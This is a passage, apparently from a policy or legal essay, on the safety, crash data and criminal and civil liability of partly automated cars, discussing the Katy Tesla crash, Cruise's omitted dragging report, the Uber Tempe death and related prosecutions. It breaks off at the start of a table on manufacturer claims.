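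In an emergency, however, there may be no time for a handover. The regulation defines an "imminent collision risk" as one that the car cannot avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². At 100 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² takes 77 metres to stop. The average driver in the meta-analysis would cover 75 metres before doing anything. It therefore makes sense that the regulation has the car perform the emergency manoeuvre itself.

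The regulation also requires the system to check itself continuously for faults and to avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A system that fails to detect a motorcycle breaks that rule, but it issues no transition demand because it has not registered a problem.

China has also issued a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4*. The industry ministry's February 2026 draft was stricter than the UN regulation about where a car should stop. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that the draft required the car to be able to move to a place where it did not hinder traffic if the driver did not respond. *China drafts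 new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) adds that this included changing lanes and parking after a driver had a stroke or fainted. The draft gave models approved before the start date another 13 months to comply.

Such a requirement makes a Level 3 car behave more like a Level 4 car when its user fails to respond. This weakens the case for treating the user as the last safeguard, though national law determines who is liable during the handover.

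### Monitoring the driver

Manufacturers can't assume that the driver of a Level 2 car is watching the road, so they build the car to check. Two common methods are measuring force on the steering wheel and pointing a camera at the driver's face. A separate United Nations regulation for Level 2 systems requires that their support not harm road safety or the driver's control over the car.

A torque sensor checks whether someone is holding the steering wheel by detecting small twists of it. This is a crude measure of supervision, because drivers supervise mostly with their eyes and the sensor cannot detect where they are looking. A driver may pass this check while reading messages with one hand on the wheel, or by hanging a weight on it. The sensor can also fail to detect the hands of an attentive driver who holds the wheel too lightly.

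A camera that tracks the driver's head, gaze and eyelids can detect a long look at a phone or the closed eyes of someone falling asleep. Sunglasses, poor light or an arm in the way may interfere with it. It also cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. In some trials, Mole and colleagues had participants listen for particular letters while supervising the car. This task did not require them to look away, so a camera would probably have classified them as attentive. In those trials, participants took over with about 0.1 seconds less to spare, and for the same degree of danger they turned the wheel about 12 percent less.

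Neither method checks what the driver believes. The driver in the motorcyclist case could have had hands on the wheel and eyes on the road and still expected the car to turn away. A monitor that worked only while the assistance was on would not have helped Shanahan, who thought the assistance was on when it was off.

Warnings change what drivers do, at least over a short period. In the 2021 simulator study, some participants received a request to monitor the road before the takeover request. The share who took the controls without looking fell from around a fifth to less than 2.6 percent. Sekadakis and Yannis associated takeover alerts with times 64.7 percent shorter. These results support timely alerts about a particular situation, but a driver who sees no danger can more easily dismiss a reminder that appears every few minutes, and may learn to nudge the wheel without looking up.

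A lockout goes further by turning the system off, perhaps for the rest of the journey, when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. This gives drivers a reason to pay attention even when they think the warnings are silly. Because a lockout is meant to change habits, experiments that last a few minutes cannot show whether it works. A better test would follow drivers for months and record whether they watch the road more, not just whether they receive fewer warnings. It should also record what they do while locked out. Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and says her car stopped her from hitting a pedestrian. A lockout would leave her driving in the dark without help, although she also needs to see the road to supervise the car properly.

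### Whether a supervised system can still be safer

Defenders of these systems can accept all of this and reply that people also drive ordinary cars badly. They get tired, look at their phones and fail to see motorcycles. A system that sometimes fails could still save lives if it prevented more crashes than it caused.

Some of the support for this view comes from interested parties. Tesla reposted a testimonial from a man with cerebral palsy who said its system let him go wherever he wanted, and described the system as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road". Such stories may be true, but Tesla chooses which ones to repeat. Li and colleagues cite research that associates wider use of connected, partly automated cars with fewer traffic conflicts. Their team includes an employee of the carmaker Changan and staff of a Chinese government recall centre. Traffic conflicts are not the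 same as crashes, and the association does not show how well drivers supervise. Good safety results from driverless taxis don't settle the question either, because those cars do not rely on a supervising driver.

Wang and Zhou's university research is more independent, but it cannot provide a crash rate because they recorded takeovers but not all the kilometres driven without incident. A fair comparison would need crashes per kilometre on the same kinds of road, with similar drivers in cars of similar age. Otherwise, a system that people mostly use on motorways in good weather will look safe regardless of its effect on safety.

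It is still possible to work out how good the supervision would have to be. A supervised system reduces injuries if

E × q × (1 − h) < b × M

Here E is how often the system makes an error that needs correcting, q is the chance that an uncorrected error injures someone, and h is the share of errors that the driver catches. M is the rate of injury crashes in manual driving, and b is the share of those crashes that the system prevents.

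Suppose the system makes one such error every 1,000 miles (1,600 km), the upper end of Mangiamele's offhand estimate, and that manual driving causes one injury accident per 1.46 million km, an older German figure cited by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. If the system prevents half of ordinary crashes and one uncorrected error in ten injures someone, the driver can miss only about one error in 180 before the car causes more injury accidents than manual driving. If one uncorrected error in a hundred injures someone, the driver can miss about one in 18. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real car, but they show that safety depends heavily on what happens after an error.

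The calculation also treats E and h as independent, which they probably are not. A better system gives drivers fewer errors to practise on and more reason to relax. If engineers halve the number of errors but drivers then miss twice as large a share of them, the system causes as many injuries as before. For injuries to fall, the software needs to improve faster than supervision declines, or the car needs to no longer depend on the driver.

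Even if supervised systems turn out to be safer on average, that does not mean the driver is to blame for the errors that get through. A driver who catches 179 out of 180 errors is doing very well, and the one they miss may have been no easier to catch than the rest, even if it injures a motorcyclist.

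## Vehicle data as evidence of who was in control

After the collision in the invented case, the driver tells the police that the car steered at the motorcyclist by itself. The manufacturer replies that the driver turned the wheel. Dents and skid marks fit either account, so an investigator needs four things from the car's data:

- **The mode.** The driver may have switched the system off, or overridden it, without noticing.
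- **What the system detected and planned.** Software that never registered the motorcyclist has a different flaw from software that registered him and chose a bad path.
- **What the car told the driver.** A warning three seconds before contact would make a late reaction harder to excuse.
- **What the driver did with the wheel and pedals, and when.**

The mode and the driver's movements show who was steering, but not whether the driver had a fair chance to prevent the collision.

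### Three kinds of record

No single device stores all of this. A car may carry up to three kinds of record, made for different purposes.

| Record | What it stores | How long | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder (the ordinary crash recorder) | Speed, braking, and accelerator or throttle position; often steering and seat belts | Usually about 5 seconds before a crash | Anyone with a commercial reading tool and legal permission |
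| Data storage system for automated driving | Times at which the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre | Months, depending on national law | Depends on national law |
| Manufacturer's own logs | Potentially camera images, detected objects, planned path, warnings and driver monitoring | Depends on the company and the model | Mainly the manufacturer, unless it shares them or a court or regulator obtains them |

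The event data recorder is usually part of the unit that controls the airbags. It keeps overwriting a few seconds of data until a crash makes it save them. No US rule requires carmakers to fit one, but 99.5 percent of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one that meets federal standards, according to *Event Data Recorders* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA, which regulates vehicle safety, requires manufacturers to make sure that a tool for reading the data is on sale within 90 days of a model's first sale. Under a 2015 federal law, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, though courts and federal safety investigators can also get them.

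This recorder was not designed to show who was driving. It only has to take two samples a second, which gives about three in the last second and a half before the car hits the motorcyclist, and the car travels 11 metres between samples. Carmakers may also record the engine throttle instead of the accelerator pedal. Software can open the throttle, so a throttle reading alone would not prove that anyone's foot was on the pedal.

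NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) lengthened the required record from five seconds to 20, with ten samples a second. The longer record would help with investigating handovers, because a five-second record could miss the car's request for the driver to take over. The extra data need little more than a kilobyte of memory per crash, but carmakers argued that they would also have to redesign components and the tools that read the data. In May 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave them a four-year phase-in starting in September 2028.

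UN Regulation No. 157 requires the dedicated recorder in Level 3 lane-keeping cars. It stores a dated list of events, including what caused the system to switch off. The list could show that a Level 3 system was driving when the car hit someone and had made no takeover request, but not why. Germany requires the data to be deleted after six months, or three years if the car was in an accident, and gives access to people who need it for a legal claim over the accident. Regulation No. 157 does not cover Level 2 cars. For the car in the invented case, the evidence that the software missed the motorcyclist would probably exist only in the manufacturer's logs.

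### The accelerator in Katy

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, with a 30 mph (48 km/h) speed limit. It went straight through the junction at the end of the street and into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, and told paramedics that the car was on "Autopilot". He said he had changed the music during a food delivery and eventually passed out, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

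Three days after the crash, Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account on social media. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as writing that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%" and kept it pressed even after the crash. Stan (2026) pointed out that week, in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, that investigators had not yet confirmed what the car was doing.

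Police soon obtained their own data by downloading the car's records and searching Butler's phone with his consent. According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the accelerator was fully pressed within the last six seconds before the crash and the car was traveling at 73 mph (117 km/h). Investigators found no mechanical fault. Reuters adds that nobody used the brake in the final minute. A crash recorder that saves 5 or even 20 seconds of data could not show this, so the detail must have come from a longer log.

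On 15 July the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its preliminary findings. Data from the car indicated that Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The data therefore supported both Butler's claim that he had been using the system and Tesla's claim that he had overridden it.

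If the data are accurate, the software did not choose the speed. Associated Press (2026) took the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame, and The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* went further, saying it "clears" the software in this crash. That conclusion is premature because the NTSB is still investigating every aspect of the crash and has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary report also leaves out the steering, which a system can continue to control while the driver overrides its speed. According to the court documents, the car was supposed to turn left but the steering wheel turned right. The documents do not make clear whether this happened at the final junction, where the NTSB describes a compulsory right turn.

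The pedal position also does not show why Butler pressed the pedal. He may have wanted the car to go faster. Police found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which could explain why he would nudge the car along, but not why he would hold the pedal to the floor while heading for a house. He may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake. Drivers who do this tend to press harder when the car fails to slow down, which would account for the full pedal, the unused brake and the pressure after impact. Or he may have passed out, as he said. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, but a brief faint can leave no detectable sign. Footage of the driver, if the car saved any, might help distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because a man who deliberately floors the accelerator on a residential street deserves far more blame than one who faints.

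Investigators may also ask whether the car should have resisted. Drivers can override Full Self-Driving with the accelerator at any time, according to The Next Web, and there are good reasons to allow this, such as getting out of the way of a lorry. But if a car detects that the road is about to end, that is strong evidence that full acceleration is a mistake. Under the ranking of reasons that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used as an example, the car would block it. A more cautious design might limit the power and sound an alarm, unless the driver pressed again. To judge Tesla's design, investigators would need to know whether the car had detected the end of the road or the house, and whether it warned Butler. Avila's family is suing both Butler and Tesla, and the pedal data alone do not settle their claim that the design was defective.

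### Which crashes companies must report

The NTSB investigates few crashes in such detail. To find out about others, NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators since 2021 to report certain crashes on public roads. The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

A crash counts if a Level 2 or automated driving system was on, or someone tried to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over. Without this rule, a company could leave out a crash because its software had stopped controlling the car just before impact. When NHTSA investigated Teslas that had hit stopped emergency vehicles, it reported in 2022 that Autopilot had on average stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact.

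NHTSA kept the 30-second limit although some commenters questioned it. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the limit allows for the time a handover takes and for drivers who are confused about which mode is on. A car travels 667 metres in 30 seconds at 80 km/h, so the rule will catch some crashes that had nothing to do with automation. That is acceptable because a report does not assign fault. The Katy crash counts even though the driver overrode the system. A crash like Kyle Shanahan's, in which the driver wrongly thought the system was on, may not count if the system had been off for more than 30 seconds.

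Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and file monthly reports on many minor crashes. Lying or failing to report can cost a company $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

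The 2025 version kept the order but loosened its requirements. NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five, and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes in which a car needed towing but nothing worse happened. It also dropped most duplicate reports and exempted some crashes of automated driving systems that cause no more than $1,000 of damage. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, was glad that the programme survived but objected that the changes removed useful reports and did little about underreporting. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged for now and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation.

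The reports are a poor basis for comparing companies. NHTSA does not collect the distance each fleet drives, so a company with more crashes may just have more cars. The duty to report begins when a company learns of an alleged crash from any source, including a news story, but a manufacturer whose cars transmit data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Some companies also reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, an error that NHTSA is trying to correct.

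Nobody independently verifies each report before it is submitted. NHTSA argues that verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh, and that it can check reports against police records, news stories and complaints. This makes sense for an early warning, but it is less reassuring if the company's description is the main evidence of what its car did.

### What Cruise left out

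In October 2023, Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, gave regulators an incomplete description of a crash in San Francisco. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over as a minimal risk manoeuvre, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it.

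Cruise had video of the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. In several meetings, staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and relied on it to show the dragging, which they did not mention. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report to NHTSA that the standing order required.

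Omitting the dragging changed who seemed responsible, because it left only a crash that a human driver had caused and that the Cruise car could perhaps not have avoided. After stopping, the car had moved again and dragged a badly injured woman, making her situation worse. Engineers needed to correct that behaviour in every Cruise car, and regulators had to decide whether the cars should stay on the road in the meantime.

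California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and the company's misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. These sums were small compared with the billions General Motors had invested, and losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

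The case supports mandatory reporting, because a written duty gave prosecutors something to enforce. It also shows the limits of relying on a company's own summary, because the regulators needed to watch the full recording without the company choosing what to point out.

### Who should have access

The company that holds the most detailed record of a crash may also have to pay damages for it. Tesla is a party to the NTSB investigation in Katy and a defendant in the family's lawsuit. Elluswamy's early statement for Tesla about the pedal matched the later findings, but the public could not check it when he made it. Victims face the same problem in court, as in the dispute over Tesla's data after a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. Drivers need access to the data too. In the motorcyclist's case, an attentive driver might need the manufacturer's logs to prove that the car gave no warning.

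Privacy is a serious objection to wider access. SAE International's committee on crash recorders opposed the 20-second record partly because it thinks recorders should help reconstruct crashes, not monitor drivers. According to NHTSA, the committee argued that the extra seconds would capture behaviour unrelated to the crash and could mislead investigators who lacked evidence from the scene. The objection is weaker for a car with a Level 2 system, because what the driver was doing 15 seconds earlier may explain a late reaction. It is stronger for manufacturers' logs, which can include months of a person's movements and video of passers-by.

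Companies also want to protect trade secrets, because detailed logs could help a rival work out how their software detects objects and plans a route. NHTSA lets them request confidentiality for the software version, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. If NHTSA accepts the request, it cannot share that information even with state governments. Secrecy about the operational design domain is hard to defend, because drivers need to know the system's limits to use the car safely. The injured motorcyclist would also want to know whether the system was operating on a road it was never designed for.

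Most of these objections apply to publishing the data, and are much weaker against showing them to investigators and the people involved in a crash. A court can keep a log confidential and restrict it to the minutes around the collision. Regulators could copy the rule for ordinary crash recorders and require that outsiders be able to buy a tool that reads the mode, the warnings and the driver's movements. Detection data are more difficult because an investigator may need the company's own software to interpret them, and would then depend on help from the engineers whose work is in question.

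## Blame and prosecution of the person at the wheel

Data from a car can show that the person in the driver's seat was not watching the road, but whether that makes the person guilty of a death is harder to decide. One of the best-documented cases is from Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

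Uber had fitted a Volvo with an experimental system intended to work at Level 4. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat. Uber paid her to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes, much as the driver of a Level 2 car must. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened next |
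|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | No response, as she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Software treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Software treated her as stationary, then as driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Predictions changed with each new label |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Software treated her as stationary, then as riding along the next lane |
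| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle, in the car's path | Car held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle, in the car's path | Car sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 63 km/h | Bicycle, in the car's path | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people do this, because it used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to look out for them.

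Uber deliberately programmed the car to delay braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent this one, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

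Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

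### What Vasquez and Uber each failed to do

A camera recorded Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

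The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it short of her. That margin is narrow, since the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis was 2.7 seconds, and some attentive people would have braked too late to stop. But even late braking would have reduced the force of the impact and given Herzberg more time to get clear, so the NTSB had good reason to say that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

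Uber had made this kind of lapse more likely. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to make notes on the software. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its operators but seldom looked at the recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained nine. Its test division had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations did that job as well, with no background in safety management.

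After the crash, Uber went back to using two operators, a precaution it could have kept all along. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent future ones, not to assign blame, so the order of these findings is not a ranking of guilt.

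### Two convictions without a trial

In March 2019, Arizona prosecutors said they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum prison sentence of one year, according to Scripps News. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. Her plea agreement allowed the court to reduce the felony to a misdemeanour later. The county attorney, Rachel Mitchell, called the sentence appropriate given "the mitigating and aggravating factors", according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*.

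Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death, so the plea meant they did not have to argue whether Vasquez or Uber's software had killed Herzberg. It also left that question legally unresolved.

Vasquez fits the idea of a moral crumple zone only in part. She had a real chance to prevent the death and was looking away in breach of Uber's rules, so it was fair to hold her responsible for something. But the managers who removed the second operator and left the recordings unwatched had months to reconsider those decisions, and none of them was charged.

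On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S, a car that anyone could buy. The car left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph (119 km/h) and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partly automated car.

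Riad, a limousine driver, first pleaded not guilty and then no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but the judge gave him probation in June 2023 and later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution, according to Fortune (2023). The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision* adds that the sentence included 90 days of house arrest, community service and a programme at a hospital and morgue.

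A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes. Unlike the driver in the invented case, Riad probably had time to brake. A car braking at 7 m/s² from that speed needs 78 metres to stop. If Riad could have seen the red light from 200 metres away, he had about 3.7 seconds to start braking, and he would not have needed to work out what the software would do.

Both cases ended with probation and without a trial, so no jury had to decide how much a defendant's reliance on automation should count for or against them. The two convictions are therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a driver who contested the charge.

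### What a prosecutor must prove

Offences differ from place to place, but to convict a driver over a death, prosecutors typically must prove that the driver had a duty to drive carefully, seriously breached it, and thereby caused the death.

The duty is usually the easiest part at Level 2, because switching the system on does not transfer it to the car. China's Supreme People's Court confirmed this in February 2026 in a "guiding case", which lower courts should consult in similar cases. After drinking, a man named Wang fitted a device that imitated a hand on the steering wheel, set the car going and fell asleep in the passenger seat. Police found him after the car had stopped in the middle of a road. The court ruled that the assistance system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject", according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology*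 (2026), which implies that Wang was still the driver when he was in the passenger seat.

Wang, a drunk driver, received a short jail term and a fine of 4,000 yuan (about $574) in September 2025, although nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). Internet Info Agency (2026) describes another drunk driver, Duan, whose car travelled more than 100 km without human control and stopped in a motorway lane. Two vehicles then collided, injuring several people. Duan received a month and a half in detention and the same fine as Wang. Both men were guilty of dangerous driving, an offence that covers drunk driving whether or not anyone is hurt.

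The court published Wang's case as one of five meant to settle disputes and unify standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). The rule is clear, but Wang's guilt was never in much doubt, so his case gives judges little guidance on a sober driver who watched the road but reacted too late.

Ordinary carelessness is often not enough to convict a driver of a serious offence. Prosecutors may have to prove a serious departure from careful driving, which is harder. Criminal negligence generally means failing to notice a grave risk that any reasonable person would have noticed, while recklessness means knowing about the risk and taking it anyway.

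Prosecutors in Washington state have had to consider this in a case much like the invented motorcyclist's. In April 2024 a Tesla in stop-and-go traffic near Seattle hit the motorcycle ahead of it and killed the rider, Jeffrey Nissen, 28. The Tesla's driver told a trooper that he had been using Autopilot and looking at his phone. The Washington State Patrol's *Case Summary* identifies the system as Full Self-Driving. Fortune (2024) reports that the trooper arrested him for inattention, for using the phone and for "putting trust in the machine to drive for him".

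The next month, deputy prosecutor Tobin Darrow said he might charge the driver with vehicular homicide for disregarding other people's safety. "Letting this car do the thinking, that's a problem," he told The Daily Herald (*After Stanwood man's death, feds open probe into Tesla Autopilot feature*). In January 2026, 21 months after the crash, prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge the driver, according to *Stanwood family sues Tesla over deadly Autopilot crash* (The Daily Herald, 2026).

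Using a phone at the wheel is a much better ground for a charge than trusting the system. Everyone who uses a Level 2 system trusts it to some degree, or they would switch it off. Trust becomes culpable when a driver acts on it by doing something that makes supervision impossible. A defence lawyer could argue that trust made the driver less reckless, because someone who sincerely believes the car will stop is not knowingly risking a life. That argument is weaker if the driver had seen the car make mistakes or had dismissed its warnings.

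In the Katy case, prosecutors charged Michael Butler with manslaughter, according to Reuters, which in Texas requires recklessness. He was probably reckless if he pressed the accelerator on purpose, but not if he mistook it for the brake. If he fainted, prosecutors would have to show that an earlier choice was reckless, such as deciding to drive when he knew he might pass out.

To prove causation, a prosecutor has to show that careful driving would have made a difference. Causation is disputed in the case of Dimple Patel. Her Ford hit a stationary vehicle on a Philadelphia motorway at about 3 a.m. on 3 March 2024 while she was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Two men died, one of whom had stopped to help the other, according to ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E*. Police said Patel was drunk, and prosecutors charged her with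 homicide by driving under the influence. Her lawyer, Zak Goldstein, pointed out that for this offence the drunkenness must have caused the deaths. Ford Authority's *Ford Mustang Mach-E Driver Using BlueCruise Charged With DUI Homicide* (2024) quotes him as saying that if a driving system failed, "that may not be a homicide by DUI".

Goldstein is right about what the prosecution has to prove, but a failure of the system would not by itself clear his client, because a death can have two causes. If a sober driver would have seen the stationary vehicle and braked, Patel's drinking contributed to the deaths even though the software should have braked too. In March 2026 the NTSB attributed the crash to impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It traced the distraction to her overreliance on the system and misuse of it.

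The NTSB (2026) also found that overreliance contributed to a crash in San Antonio eight days earlier, in which another Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car and killed its driver. Two such crashes so close together suggest a problem with how people and this system work together, but they do not show that a sober driver in Philadelphia would have failed to stop.

In the invented case, suppose the driver was reading messages when the car turned towards the motorcyclist, but tests show that hardly any attentive driver could have reacted in a second and a half. The driver behaved badly, but the motorcyclist would almost certainly have suffered the same injuries if the driver had been watching. Under the causation requirement, a court could fairly punish the driver for using a phone, but not for the injuries.

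### Whom the public blames

Prosecutors and jurors bring ordinary ideas about blame to these cases. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car under shared control killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

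Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty software, and that lawmakers should therefore set safety standards for these cars instead of leaving them to the courts. Their result applies well to someone like Riad, since both he and the car missed the red light. It applies less well to an attentive driver who had no time to react and so may not have made a mistake.

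In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Siebert and colleagues asked people to divide responsibility for a crash among the driver, the car and its manufacturer. Participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

This looks like an error, and Beckers and colleagues treat it as one. But participants may have been blaming the driver for an earlier decision, such as choosing to rely on the system, much as people blame drunk drivers for choosing to drink. Such blame makes less sense if the driver was using the system as its maker intended and was watching the road.

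In other experiments, people blamed the automation more. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers who made mistakes in the same situations. The human and the machine were driving separate cars, so this does not contradict the result for shared control. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) challenges that result more directly, because its participants put more of the blame on the automation even when it and the driver had contributed equally to a crash.

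Whether the public blames the human therefore seems to depend on who was in charge in the story and what each side did wrong. All of these participants were judging short descriptions, whereas jurors may watch a video of a driver looking at a phone for five seconds, hear experts explain how poorly people supervise machines, and argue with one another before they vote.

### When a supervising driver deserves blame

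The case for holding supervising drivers responsible is that they chose to use the system, had been told to watch the road and could have done so. They are also the only people who can act when the software fails, and other road users have not agreed to the system's use. Experts saw the felony charges against Riad as a warning to other drivers not to rely on such systems, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). The threat of prosecution will save lives if it stops some drivers from picking up their phones.

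The argument against blaming the driver is that the system wears down the attention it depends on. The NTSB wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The researcher Missy Cummings told MPR News (2025) that Tesla's drivers see the car driving well and "get a false sense of security". The company can foresee this because it has read the research, or ought to have.

The NTSB's account of Vasquez contains both arguments. It called her long glances "a typical effect of automation complacency", which makes them sound like something that happened to her. It also called a 26.5-second glance earlier in the trip a clear example of deliberate distraction. Both descriptions can be true. Complacency helps explain why watching a show seemed safe to her, but she still decided to start it before she drove off.

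That decision is a better basis for blame than her slow reaction, because a driver who gets drunk, starts a film or fits a device to defeat the steering wheel sensor has time to think and does not need fast reflexes. The case for blaming such a driver is strong if watching the road would probably have prevented the harm. The difficulty of staying alert is then a reason for a lighter sentence but not an excuse.

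The opposite extreme is a driver who was watching the road when the car failed without alerting them and left less time to react than most attentive people need. That driver deserves no blame for the collision, however many warnings the manufacturer gave, because being told to intervene does not make a person able to do it in time.

The hardest case is a sober driver who was not using a phone but whose mind wandered after an hour of uneventful supervision. A very careful person might have taken a break or driven manually for a while, so mild criticism may be fair, but a serious criminal conviction would be hard to justify. Criminal negligence is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do, and most reasonable people's minds wander in those conditions. The threat of prison would also do little to prevent such lapses, since people do not decide to let their attention drift.

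Even a driver who deserves blame may not deserve all of it. Vasquez could have put her phone away, and Uber could have kept a second person in the car.

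## Manufacturer liability for defects and misleading claims

Unlike a criminal court, which decides whether a defendant is guilty, a civil court often also has to decide how much of the harm each person or company caused. An injured person can sue the driver and the manufacturer together, and a jury may find the driver two-thirds at fault and the manufacturer one-third. The manufacturer's share can matter a great deal to the victim, because a driver's insurance may not cover a lifetime of medical care.

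### Four kinds of claim

In the United States, an injured person can usually bring four kinds of claim against a manufacturer, separately or together. The rules vary by state, and the ones described here are mainly Florida's.

| Claim | What the injured person must prove | How it might apply to the motorcyclist |
|---|---|---|
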